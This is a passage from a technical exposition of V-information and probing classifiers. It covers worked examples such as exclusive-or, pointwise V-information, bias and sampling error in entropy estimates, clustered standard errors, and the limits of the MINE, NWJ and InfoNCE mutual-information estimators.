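*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a broader theory in which computation can create information. Its measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. V-information suits probing because it is always defined for a label to be predicted, which epiplexity does not require.

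A two-bit example shows how a layer can create V-information. Let R be two independent fair bits, a and b, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. R determines Y, so the mutual information between R and Y is 1 bit.

A linear classifier computes a score s(a,b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) as the probability that Y is 1. Its loss is log₂(1 + eˢ) when Y is 0 and log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when Y is 1. Over the four equally likely inputs, the expected loss is therefore the average of the function log₂(1 + eᵗ) at these four values of t:

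s(0,0), s(1,1), −s(0,1), −s(1,0)

Because s is linear, s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0), so the four values sum to zero. The function log₂(1 + eᵗ) is convex (it curves upwards), so its average over values with mean zero is at least its value at zero, which is 1 bit. No choice of weights does better than ignoring R, so the linear V-information is exactly 0.

Accuracy would have suggested otherwise, because the linear rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" is correct for three of the four inputs. But any linear classifier that assigns higher probability to this rule's answers increases its log loss on the fourth input by at least as much as it reduces it on the other three combined.

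A network with two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), removes the obstacle.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combination h₁ − 2h₂ equals Y. A final score of k(2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1) is therefore k when Y is 1 and −k when Y is 0, and the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on every input. The loss is about 0.01 bits for k = 5 and less than 0.0001 bits for k = 10. It approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it, so the definition needs an infimum. For the family of such networks, H_V(Y|R) is 0 and the V-information is 1 bit.

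Suppose a model stores a and b in one layer and computes h₁ and h₂ in the next. A linear probe extracts 0 bits from the earlier layer and 1 bit from the later one, even though the later layer is a function of the earlier one. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers, so it does not reflect the computation between them.

A drawback of limiting the predictor is that V-entropy does not in general obey the chain rule, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The method for properties with many parts relies on this rule. In the same example, the three labels a, b and their exclusive-or have a joint entropy of 2 bits. A chain of linear classifiers has a loss of 1 bit when predicting a, 1 bit when predicting b, and 1 bit when predicting the exclusive-or from a and b, for a total of 3 bits. Adding up the losses of weak classifiers can thus overstate the joint entropy even with unlimited data.

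### When V-information is smaller or larger than mutual information

If V contains every possible predictor, one of them outputs the true probabilities, so the KL penalty is zero and V-information equals mutual information. With smaller families, V-information reduces to other familiar quantities.

Consider predictors that output a normal distribution for a numerical property. The variance is fixed at ½, and the mean is a linear function of the vector or, for the null input, any constant. The loss on one example, in nats, is

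−ln q(y|r) = (y − mean)² + ½ ln π

The constant ½ ln π appears in both V-entropies and cancels. What remains is the variance of Y minus the variance left over after a linear regression:

I_V(R→Y) = R² · Var(Y)

Here R² is the coefficient of determination, the share of the variance that the regression explains. It is unrelated to the representation R. For a property with several components, Var(Y) is the sum of their variances.

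This quantity depends on the unit of measurement. In the earlier example of heights, the standard deviation was 0.1 metres, and knowing R reduced it to 0.05 metres. If the relation is linear, R² is 0.75. With heights in metres, the variance is 0.01 and the V-information is 0.0075 nats, but with heights in centimetres, the variance is 100 and the V-information is 75 nats. The mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, in either unit.

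V-information can therefore exceed mutual information, and subtracting one definition from the other shows when:

I_V(R→Y) − I(R;Y) = [H_V(Y) − H(Y)] − [H_V(Y|R) − H(Y|R)]

Each bracket is the extra loss that the family's limits cause, without the representation R and with it. A variance of ½ is far too small for human heights in centimetres, so without R the family's best prediction is overconfident and has an extra loss of 96.8 nats. With R, the predictions are closer to the true heights, and the extra loss falls to 22.5 nats. Most of the 75 nats come from this reduction in the loss caused by the unsuitable variance.

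For this reason, *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) describes V-information as neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. That is true in general, but in the usual probing set-up, where the classifier can match any label frequencies, V-information is at most the mutual information, because the first bracket is zero and the second can't be negative. For numerical properties, letting the probe learn the width of its distribution, as in the previous section, removes the dependence on units.

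### Hiding an attribute from one family

A representation can have no V-information for one family of predictors and plenty for another, and Xu and colleagues showed that this matters in practice. Some methods for fair machine learning train one model to turn data about people into features that should not reveal a sensitive attribute such as gender. They train a second model to predict the attribute from the features, and adjust the features until it fails. When the second model is a classifier from a family V, this procedure minimises the features' V-information about the attribute.

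The experiment used three datasets: adults' incomes, with gender as the sensitive attribute; German credit applicants, with age; and health records, with combinations of age and gender. It also used three families of predictors. One predicted the attribute by a vote of the training examples, weighted by distance, and the others were neural networks with two and three layers. The researchers trained features to keep one family at a time from predicting the attribute, then tried to predict it from those features with all three.

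The features usually leaked least to the family they had been trained against and more to the others. In one case, features trained against the distance-weighted vote looked evenly mixed when plotted, yet a two-layer network still predicted the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857. A claim that features hide an attribute is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of attackers.

### Who chooses the family, and on what grounds

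The same dependence on V is a problem for probing, since a researcher can change the result by changing the family. *Conditional probing* answers that the family is a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a weighted sum of the vector's components is enough to predict the part of speech. On this view, the theorem of Pimentel and colleagues shows only that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

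In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt defends the idea with imaginary boxes that receive logic puzzles. The task in each puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. One box outputs the solution in two nonsense words, and a coin toss when the box was built decided which word means "true". Another box outputs an arbitrary serial number for each puzzle. Both outputs have the same mutual information with the solution as the puzzle does. But anyone who works out which nonsense word means "true" can read the first box's answers, while someone given the serial number still has to solve the puzzle. The first box is interesting because its decoder is simple, even though someone has to learn the decoder from examples.

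V-information explains well what a positive result means. If a linear probe extracts nearly all of the label's entropy, the model has put the information in a simple form that it didn't have in the input text. A negative result is less informative because it only counts against a linear encoding, and the model may still encode the property in another form.

The theory leaves the choice of V to the researcher. *Conditional probing* recommends choosing it for reasons outside the theory and deliberately doesn't say which family is correct, though its own experiments use linear classifiers. It notes that some researchers prefer simple families, some prefer complex ones, and others measure at several levels of complexity.

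Knowing the purpose of the measurement can settle much of this disagreement. Someone who wants to know whether an attribute is safely hidden should use the strongest attacker the features might face. Someone looking for unexpectedly simple structure should use a simple family, since success with a complex one wouldn't be surprising. The choice is hardest when the question is what the model itself can use. The model's next layer begins by applying linear maps to the vector, which is a reason to prefer linear probes, but the later layers together compute a highly non-linear function. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe gets no information about the answer from the earlier layer, even though the next layer computes the answer from both bits.

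When the purpose of the measurement doesn't determine the predictor family, it is best to report results for several nested families, such as linear classifiers and then networks of increasing width. For classifiers with a softmax and a free constant, the true V-information never falls along such a sequence, and the point at which it rises is informative. We learn more about the exclusive-or by seeing it rise from 0 bits with a linear classifier to 1 bit with two hidden units than from either number alone. Each family needs a limit on its width, because networks with a single hidden layer of unlimited width can approximate any reasonable predictor, and the measurement would again be of mutual information.

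Hewitt considers the objection that a model's knowledge should not grow when somebody invents a better way to extract it. He replies that we can either accept that knowledge is relative to whoever is trying to extract it, or treat each extraction method as proving a lower bound on the model's knowledge. The second reply is risky because, if every possible extractor counts, the bounded quantity is mutual information again, and by that measure a table of serial numbers contains as much information as BERT's representations. The first reply is more consistent with V-information, but it gives up any single figure for what a representation contains.

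V-information also measures only part of how easy it is to extract information from a representation. It depends on how well the best predictor in the family performs, but not on how many examples it takes to find that predictor, which codelength measures also reflect.

### Pointwise V-information

An average over thousands of words can hide which words a representation helps with. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore defined pointwise V-information (PVI) for a single example:

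PVI(r→y) = −log₂ g(y|∅) + log₂ g′(y|r)

Here g is the family's best predictor given the null input, and g′ is its best predictor given the representation r. PVI is the number of bits by which using r reduces the loss on the true label y. Its average over the distribution is the V-information.

Suppose a calibrated probe predicts the fair true-or-false label from the first section and is right 90% of the time. Without R, every label takes 1 bit to encode. When the probe is right, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the PVI is 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.848 bits. When it is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, and the PVI is 1 + log₂ 0.1 = −2.322 bits. The weighted average is 0.531 bits, the same as before.

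PVI is negative whenever the probe, given the representation, assigns the true label a probability lower than the label's overall frequency. This can happen even when the prediction is correct. If 90% of words are nouns and the probe gives a particular noun a 60% chance of being one, the prediction is right, but the PVI is log₂(0.6/0.9) = −0.585 bits.

Strongly negative PVI values can point to bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues ranked sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical by their PVI, using text as the input and fine-tuned versions of BERT as the family. They judged some of the ten sentences with the lowest values to be mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed" (−3.5 bits), which the dataset marks as ungrammatical. Others in the ten, such as "Wash you!", were labelled correctly but BERT got them wrong, so a low PVI is a reason to check a label but doesn't prove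 that it is wrong.

Averaging PVI over a subset shows where the information comes from. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When BERT saw only the words that the two sentences shared, the mean PVI was 0.42 bits for entailment, 0.30 for contradiction and 0.18 for neutral pairs. These averages measure how much the shared words help a predictor trained on all three labels. They differ from the V-information of each subset, which is zero because a subset with only one label has no entropy.

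In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) applied the method to datasets of human preferences between two answers from a language model. They found that the difference in length between the answers often helped predict which one people preferred. Filtering the examples by PVI before training improved the model. They counted a V-information estimate as positive only if it exceeded 0.01 bits, because an estimate from finite data can be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero.

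PVI values for single examples are less reliable than averages, because two probes from the same family can have nearly the same overall loss and still disagree about particular examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared PVI across four language models and found correlations above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar dataset, where the models could use much less information. Researchers who draw conclusions about individual words should therefore train several probes and check that their values agree, especially when average V-information is low.

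## How large the errors are and which way they run

An average over a finite test set is more reliable than a value for a single word, but it is still an estimate. A researcher who measures a loss of 0.52 bits needs to know how far the conditional entropy could be from that figure, and on which side. Write L̂(q) for a probe's average loss on the test set and L(q), as before, for its expected loss. The two differ by chance, and adding this difference to the two gaps from the previous section gives

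L̂(q) = H(Y|R) + [H_V(Y|R) − H(Y|R)] + [L(q) − H_V(Y|R)] + [L̂(q) − L(q)]

The brackets are the approximation gap, the estimation gap and the sampling noise of the test set.

| Part of the error | Sign | What reduces it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation gap | Zero or positive | A larger family | More data, better training |
| Estimation gap | Zero or positive | More training data, better training | More test data |
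| Sampling noise | Either | More test data | More training data, a larger family |

A linear probe for the exclusive-or of two bits has an approximation gap of 1 bit, no matter how much training data is used. A larger family of probes would close that gap, but it usually widens the estimation gap because there are many more probes to choose from with the same data.

### Which way the errors run

Training never touches the test data, so the trained probe is a fixed function as far as the test set is concerned. Averaged over all the test sets that a researcher might have drawn, its test loss is exactly L(q). Neither gap can be negative, so

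E[test loss] = L(q) ≥ H_V(Y|R) ≥ H(Y|R)

The loss on the training data has the opposite bias. Take any fixed predictor q′ in the family. The lowest loss that any member of the family reaches on the training data is at most the loss of q′ on the same data. Averaged over training sets, the loss of q′ is L(q′), so the expected minimum is at most L(q′). This holds for every q′ in the family and therefore also for the infimum, which is the V-entropy. Putting the two results together,

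E[minimum training loss] ≤ H_V(Y|R) ≤ E[test loss]

The two losses bracket the V-entropy only on average, so it can fall outside a single pair of measurements. The training loss is also a lower bound only if training reaches the true minimum. A run that stops early or penalises large weights can end with a training loss above H_V(Y|R). The bracket doesn't measure the approximation gap either. For a linear probe on the exclusive-or, both losses approach 1 bit as the data grow, while H(Y|R) is 0.

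When R takes only a few values, the width of the bracket is easy to work out. The best probe on the training data is then a lookup table of observed frequencies, and its training loss is the plug-in estimate of the conditional entropy. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, proved that this estimate is too low on average and that its expected value never falls as the sample grows. With N examples, the shortfall is approximately

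(number of possible pairs of R and Y − number of possible values of R) / 2N nats

The numerator is the number of free probabilities in the table. If R is one of 10,000 equally common words and each word can have two tags, there are 20,000 word-tag pairs, and the numerator is 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000. With 200,000 examples, the training loss is too low by 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits.

The proof that the estimate rises with N also holds for any family of probes. A large sample can be split into smaller ones, and a single probe fitted to all of them can't have a lower average loss than separate probes fitted to each.

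Standard large-sample theory gives the same formula for ordinary probes. If the family contains the true distribution and has k free parameters, the minimum training loss is too low by about k/2N nats and the test loss is too high by about k/2N. A linear probe for a binary label on a 4,096-component vector has 4,097 parameters. With 100,000 training examples, each error is about 0.020 nats, or 0.030 bits, which is small enough for most purposes. With 4,000 examples, the formula no longer holds, because the probe has more parameters than examples and can generally fit even random labels with a training loss near zero. The lower end of the bracket is still valid, but it only shows that the V-entropy is not negative.

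The same divergence can appear within a single training run of a network. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared exactly 4 bits of information through ten hidden variables, then trained networks to estimate the mutual information. These networks score pairs of vectors instead of predicting labels, but they overfit in the same way as probes. With 256 pairs, the estimate on the training data climbed past 4 bits, and nothing in the curve marked where it became too high. The estimate on held-out data rose at first and then collapsed.

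Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training at the epoch where the held-out estimate peaks but report the training estimate from that epoch. This worked well in most of their tests. For a probe, the training loss at that epoch could be too high or too low, while the held-out loss errs in a known direction, so the held-out loss is the better choice for anyone who wants a bound.

A plug-in estimate of the label entropy H(Y) from n test labels with m possible values is too low by about (m − 1)/(2n) nats. With 16 tags and 1,000 words, that is 0.0075 nats, or 0.011 bits. Since the estimate of H(Y) is too low and the estimate of H(Y|R) is too high, both errors make the estimated mutual information too low.

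### Sampling noise and correlated tokens

The worked example in the first section had a probe that gives 80% probability to the value R indicates and is right 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.322 bits when it is right and 2.322 bits when it is wrong. The standard deviation of the loss is the distance between these two values times the standard deviation of a 90–10 coin:

2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 bits

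The standard error of an average over n independent examples is the standard deviation divided by √n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it with every test score of a language model, and the formula applies equally to a probe's loss. With a standard deviation of 0.6 bits and 1,000 independent test cases, the standard error is 0.6/√1,000 = 0.019 bits, so the 95% confidence interval is ±0.037 bits. Overconfidence increases both the loss and the noise. If the same probe gave its answers 99% probability, the standard deviation would be 2.0 bits.

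Such an interval is for L(q), the expected loss of this particular probe, and is easy to misread as an interval for the true conditional entropy. If the test loss equals its expected value, 0.522 bits, the interval runs from 0.485 to 0.559 bits. The true conditional entropy, 0.469 bits, lies outside it because this probe has a KL penalty of 0.053 bits. A larger test set would only narrow the interval around 0.522.

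The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent, which tokens from one text are not. If an unusual style misleads the probe at one word, it will probably mislead the probe at other words of the same text too, so each further word adds less new evidence than a word from a new text would. Survey statisticians measure this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation. The variance of the average grows by a factor of

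1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of tokens per text and ρ is the correlation between the losses of two tokens from the same text. Suppose the 1,000 test tokens come from 50 texts of 20 tokens each and ρ is only 0.1. The factor is 2.9, so the standard error rises from 0.019 to 0.032 bits, and the 1,000 tokens are worth about 345 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 50, and the standard error would be 0.085 bits.

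Correlations in real data can be large. Miller compared the ordinary standard error with a clustered one, which adds up the products of deviations within each cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large. By this measure, the test has the precision of roughly 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so the correction has to be computed for each test.

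A clustered bootstrap estimates the same interval by simulation. It draws whole texts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test set, recomputes the average loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this method when a test set has several answers to the same question or several questions about the same passage.

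Both methods need a fair number of texts. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, because clustered standard errors are too small below that. With 11 to 20 clusters, significance tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found a similar failure in simulated data with clustered questions, where a Bayesian model that included the clusters did better. For probing, a test set of 50,000 tokens from ten books is therefore small, because it has only ten clusters.

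### A guarantee for finite samples

A standard error treats the probe as fixed. Xu and colleagues proved a bound that also allows for the search through the family. It concerns the empirical V-information, Î_V(R→Y). To compute it, a researcher finds the lowest average loss without R and the lowest average loss with R, both on the same N examples, and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose that every log-probability the family can assign lies between −B and B. Then for any δ between 0 and 0.5, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

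|I_V(R→Y) − Î_V(R→Y)| ≤ 4ℜ_N(G_V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of examples, which the theorem assumes to be independent.
- B is the limit on the log-probabilities, in nats. (It has nothing to do with a baseline.)
- δ sets the confidence level. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with a probability of at least 90%.
- G_V is the set of functions g(r,y) = log q(y|r), one for each predictor q in V.
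- ℜ_N(G_V) is the Rademacher complexity of that set, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise.

To define the complexity, attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each example. Then

ℜ_N(G_V) = E[ sup |(1/N) Σ σᵢ g(rᵢ,yᵢ)| ]

where the supremum runs over all g in G_V. If some predictor's log-probabilities line up with almost any pattern of signs, the complexity is high, and a low training loss is weak evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

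The proof bounds the largest difference, over the family, between a predictor's average loss on the sample and its expected loss. Replacing one example can change this largest difference by at most 2B/N. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest difference exceeds its expected value by no more than B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N). That expected value is at most 2ℜ_N(G_V). Applying the argument once to H_V(Y) and once to H_V(Y|R) doubles both terms of the bound and the probability of failure.

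Now take B = 5 nats, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The second term alone is

2 × 5 × √(2 × 2.996 / 10,000) = 0.24 nats

or 0.35 bits, over a third of the entropy of a fair binary label. Reducing this term to 0.01 nats would take about 6 million examples. And B = 5 is already restrictive, since it forbids the probe from giving any label a probability below 0.7%. An ordinary softmax has no such limit, so the theorem applies only to probes with restricted outputs or weights.

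The bound also includes four times a complexity term. For many families, this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For a network flexible enough to give each training label any allowed probability, it stays near B/2, which adds about 10 nats and makes the bound larger than any error that could occur.

The guarantee matters mainly in principle. It shows that V-information can be estimated from finite data at a known rate whatever the distribution, while no such guarantee exists for mutual information without assumptions about the distribution. It is far too pessimistic to use as an error bar. In one simulation, Xu and colleagues needed only about 100 samples to recover which of several ten-dimensional variables were directly linked. That task requires only ranking the estimates correctly, which is easier than getting each value right, but the result still suggests that typical errors are far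 smaller than the worst case.

The theorem covers the loss minimised on the training data, whereas most probing studies report the loss on held-out data. Because the probe is chosen before the test set is used, a bound for the held-out loss needs no complexity term. With B = 5, 10,000 test examples and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the test loss within 0.06 nats of L(q). The ordinary standard error gives a tighter 90% interval of plus or minus 0.007 nats for the probe with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. Neither figure bounds the distance between L(q) and H_V(Y|R), which Xu's theorem does address.

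### Why a difference can have the wrong sign

Many studies care less about one conditional entropy than about a difference between two, such as how much more a contextual vector reveals than the word alone. Subtracting two upper bounds does not give a bound. Let R₁ and R₂ be two representations, q₁ and q₂ their probes, and K₁ and K₂ the probes' expected KL penalties. Then

L(q₁) − L(q₂) = [H(Y|R₁) − H(Y|R₂)] + K₁ − K₂

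The bracket is the true gain from using R₂ instead of R₁. The error, K₁ − K₂, is positive if the probe on R₁ fits worse than the probe on R₂, and negative if it fits better. Pimentel and colleagues used this to show that the true gain is at least the measured gain minus K₁ and at most the measured gain plus K₂. Nobody can compute these limits, because K₁ and K₂ depend on the unknown true probabilities. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* found the same kind of error when the comparison is with randomised labels instead of a second representation. In both cases the error is small if the two probes fit about equally well.

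The errors in two entropy estimates often don't cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose R₁ is a word vector with 300 components, R₂ is a layer's vector with 4,096, and a linear probe is trained on 50,000 examples to predict a binary label from each. By the k/2N rule, the penalty is 0.003 nats for the probe on R₁ and 0.041 for the probe on R₂. The difference, 0.038 nats or 0.055 bits, favours the smaller vector. If R₂ has 0.03 bits more information about the label, the measured gain will therefore be about −0.025 bits. The same may have happened to Pimentel and colleagues with BERT in several languages.

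A negative difference in V-information may also be real, because encrypting text reduces the information a limited family of predictors can extract from it. A researcher can't tell from the sign alone whether the representation is worse or its probe had more to learn.

Comparisons between layers of the same model are safer, since the vectors have the same size and the probes have the same number of parameters, but the penalties can still differ. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) estimates how much information the layers of simulated neurons hold about the labels of images. Each layer's complete output depends on the input only through the layer before it, so by the data-processing inequality the true mutual information can't rise from the first layer to the fifth. The paper therefore treats any rise in the estimates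 as a reason to check the estimator rather than as a finding about the network.

Sampling noise is the only part of the error in the difference between two probes' losses that is easy to reduce. If both probes are tested on the same examples, hard examples tend to raise both losses, so much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the differences on individual examples. Suppose each loss has a standard error of 0.019 bits and the losses have a correlation of 0.8 across examples. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.027 bits for the difference, while the paired calculation gives 0.012. When examples come in groups, the standard error of the paired differences also needs to be clustered by group.

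### What the remedies correct

Training the same probe several times from different random starting points shows how much the result depends on luck in training, but it doesn't reveal an error that all the runs share. Ten linear probes can reach nearly the same loss on the exclusive-or because they all have the same approximation gap. The study of dendritic networks reports intervals over ten trained seeds and warns that they do not correct its estimator's bias. In probing, repeated seeds are most useful when their losses vary widely, which suggests that training often fails to find the best member of the family.

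**Shuffled labels.** The same study subtracts the average estimate obtained after shuffling the labels. Shuffling removes all the true information, so whatever remains is error. When the true information is zero, this removes the bias exactly. Otherwise the bias may differ, and the paper does not treat its corrected values as accurate in absolute size. A probe trained on shuffled labels often has a larger estimation gap than one trained on real labels, because it can only fit noise. Adding that gap back to the real estimate could therefore overcorrect. Shuffling works better as a test for overfitting. If the held-out loss on shuffled labels is well above H(Y), the probe is overfitting badly.

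A researcher can plot a learning curve by training the probe on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training data, and measuring each version's loss on the same test set. If the loss is still falling when all the data is used, part of the estimation gap remains. If it has levelled off, either the gap is small or the training method is failing to find a better probe. Plotting the minimum training loss as well helps to distinguish these cases, because the training and test curves should converge on the V-entropy from opposite sides.

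Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated the information shared by two noisy photographs of the same kind of object. When they trained the whole network from scratch, the estimate was still rising at about 100,000 samples. It levelled off quickly when they froze a pretrained image network and trained only the layers on top. Probing resembles the frozen case, which is encouraging, but a curve that flattens early means only that this family of probes has little left to learn from these vectors.

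If the estimation gap is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, a straight line through the test losses plotted against 1/N reaches the V-entropy at 1/N = 0. Suppose the test loss is 0.560 bits with 10,000 training examples and 0.515 bits with 20,000. Doubling the data halves the gap, so the drop of 0.045 bits equals the gap that remains, and the extrapolated value is 0.515 − 0.045 = 0.470 bits.

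Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, used this method to estimate how much the activity of large populations of neurons reveals about which of 32 stimuli an animal is seeing. With K stimuli, M neurons and T recorded responses, the bias from finite data is of the order of K(M + 1)/2T, which is again close to the number of fitted probabilities divided by twice the sample size. To correct for this bias, they repeated the estimate on fractions of the data and extended the line to infinite data. The corrections were small in every recording, so the study is not a hard test of extrapolation. Their model also assumes that neurons respond independently once the stimulus is known, and in the salamander retina it missed strong correlations between cells. Neither more data nor extrapolation can correct an error caused by a wrong assumption of that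 kind.

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested extrapolation much more thoroughly. Their protocol splits the data into one to ten equal parts, averages the estimates for each number of parts, and checks whether the averages lie on a line. If they do, the line gives an estimate for infinite data, with an interval. Otherwise, the researcher reports that the estimation failed. The protocol matched or beat a standard estimator on a suite of 40 benchmark tasks. For two 50-dimensional normal vectors that share 1.62 nats of information, the standard estimator gave 1.40 and the protocol 1.60 ± 0.03. For pairs of noisy digit images that share only the identity of the digit, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, compared with a true value of 3.32. Some of the improvement may come from the protocol's rule for stopping training rather than from extrapolation.

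The success depended on simple structure. When the 4 shared bits were spread over 100 or 500 hidden variables instead of ten, the estimates stayed well below the true value even with about 100,000 samples, because each variable's contribution was too weak to detect.

These tests used networks that score pairs, and the results may not carry over to the held-out loss of a probe. The gap of a large network can shrink more slowly than 1/N. If it shrinks as 1/√N, extending a line through the losses at N/2 and N removes only 41% of the gap at N. The extrapolated loss can also fall below the V-entropy, so it is no longer an upper bound in expectation. It is sensible to report the measured test loss as the bound and the extrapolated loss beside it as a best guess.

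When the goal is to estimate H(Y|R), only a larger family of networks can reduce the approximation gap. As the family grows, the test loss typically falls at first, then rises once the estimation gap grows faster than the approximation gap shrinks. The family size that minimizes test loss depends on the amount of training data. If a network with one hidden layer beats deeper ones when trained on 5,000 examples, that may be too few to train the deeper ones, and the order may reverse with 500,000.

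## Other estimators of mutual information and their limits

A probe has to assign a probability to every possible value of the property. This is easy for parts of speech but hard when the property is a vector of thousands of numbers, such as another layer's activations or an entire image. Several estimators avoid modelling such vectors by training a critic, a network that takes a pair (r, y) and returns a single score, T(r, y). The score should be high for true pairs, which come from the data, and low for shuffled pairs, in which y comes from another example chosen at random.

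Shuffling leaves the frequencies of r and of y unchanged but removes any relation between them. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the true pairs from the shuffled ones:

I(R;Y) = KL(p(r,y) ‖ p(r)p(y))

If R and Y are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and no critic can tell them apart.

### MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE

The best-known critic methods are MINE (mutual information neural estimation), NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan) and InfoNCE (from "noise-contrastive estimation"). Each maximises a different lower bound on the mutual information. Here E_true is an average over true pairs and E_shuf an average over shuffled pairs. All values are in nats.

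- MINE: I(R;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuf[e^T]
- NWJ: I(R;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E_shuf[e^(T−1)]
- InfoNCE: I(R;Y) ≥ ln K + E[(1/K) Σᵢ ln (e^T(rᵢ,yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^T(rᵢ,yⱼ))], where i and j run over a batch of K true pairs

MINE's bound, like a probe's, equals the mutual information minus a KL divergence. Multiplying the probability of each shuffled pair by e^T and dividing by the total, E_shuf[e^T], gives a new distribution over pairs, m. The bound equals I(R;Y) − KL(p(r,y) ‖ m), so it is exact when m matches the distribution of true pairs, p(r,y). *Neural Entropic Estimation* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this happens only when T is the log of p(r,y)/(p(r)p(y)) plus a constant.

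NWJ's bound follows from MINE's because ln x ≤ x/e for any positive x, so it is never higher than MINE's for the same critic. But its second term is a plain average, which a sample estimates without bias. MINE subtracts the log of a sample average, which is too low on average, so its estimate for a fixed critic tends to be too high.

When a label has few values, a probe q(y|r) provides a critic for MINE, T(r,y) = ln q(y|r) − ln p(y). Averaging e^T over shuffled pairs gives Σ_y q(y|r) = 1, whose log is zero, so MINE's bound equals the probing estimate, H(Y) − L(q). Training a separate critic is therefore useful mainly when q(y|r) is hard to model.

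InfoNCE is a probe for an artificial task, identifying which of the K values of y in a batch is paired with rᵢ. Without rᵢ, all K are equally likely, so the uncertainty is ln K. A softmax over the critic's scores gives each candidate a probability, and the estimate is ln K minus the average log loss. Log loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed ln K. With a batch of 1,024, the limit is 10 bits, even if the true information is 100 bits.

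Abdelaleem and colleagues observed this ceiling with batches of 128, where it is 7 bits. When the true information was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 regardless of the amount of data. Measuring 20 bits would take a batch of over a million, and the critic would have to score about a trillion combinations of r and y. Separable critics reduce the computation by embedding r and y separately and taking the dot product of the two embeddings, but the ceiling stays the same.

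### Rare pairs and exploding variance

NWJ has no such ceiling, but its variance grows exponentially with the true information, even when the critic is perfect. Let w be the density ratio p(r,y)/(p(r)p(y)). With the best critic, NWJ's second term is the average of w over shuffled pairs. The expected value of w is 1, and its expected square is

E_shuf[w²] = E_true[w] ≥ e^(E_true[ln w]) = e^I

The first step holds because weighting shuffled pairs by w turns them into true pairs, and the second follows from Jensen's inequality. The variance of w is therefore at least e^I − 1, and the average of w over n independent shuffled pairs has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n. With 10,000 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation from this term alone is at least 0.12 nats when the true information is 5 nats, 1.5 nats when it is 10, and 220 nats when it is 20.

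The variance comes from rare shuffled pairs with very large w. Suppose, for example, that R takes a million equally likely values and Y is a copy of R, so the mutual information is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. A shuffled pair matches with probability one in a million, in which case w is a million, and otherwise w is zero. About 99% of samples of 10,000 shuffled pairs contain no match, and NWJ gives 14.8 nats. Nearly all of the rest contain one match, which raises the second term from 0 to 100 and gives an estimate of −85 nats. No single sample gives the correct value, although the average over all samples is correct.

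MINE depends on the same rare pairs. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider a critic whose scores lie between 0 and F. In the most favourable sample, every true pair scores F and every shuffled pair scores 0, so the estimate is F. But a sample of N shuffled pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of missing a kind of pair that makes up one in N of all shuffled pairs. If those pairs also scored F, they would add e^F/N to the expectation of the exponentiated score. A trustworthy lower bound has to allow for this possibility, which reduces the estimate from F to F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

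The original MINE paper claimed that a modest number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate with high confidence. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to an error in the proof. The averaged quantity is e^T, whose range grows exponentially with the range of T, but the proof applied Hoeffding's inequality as if it were T.

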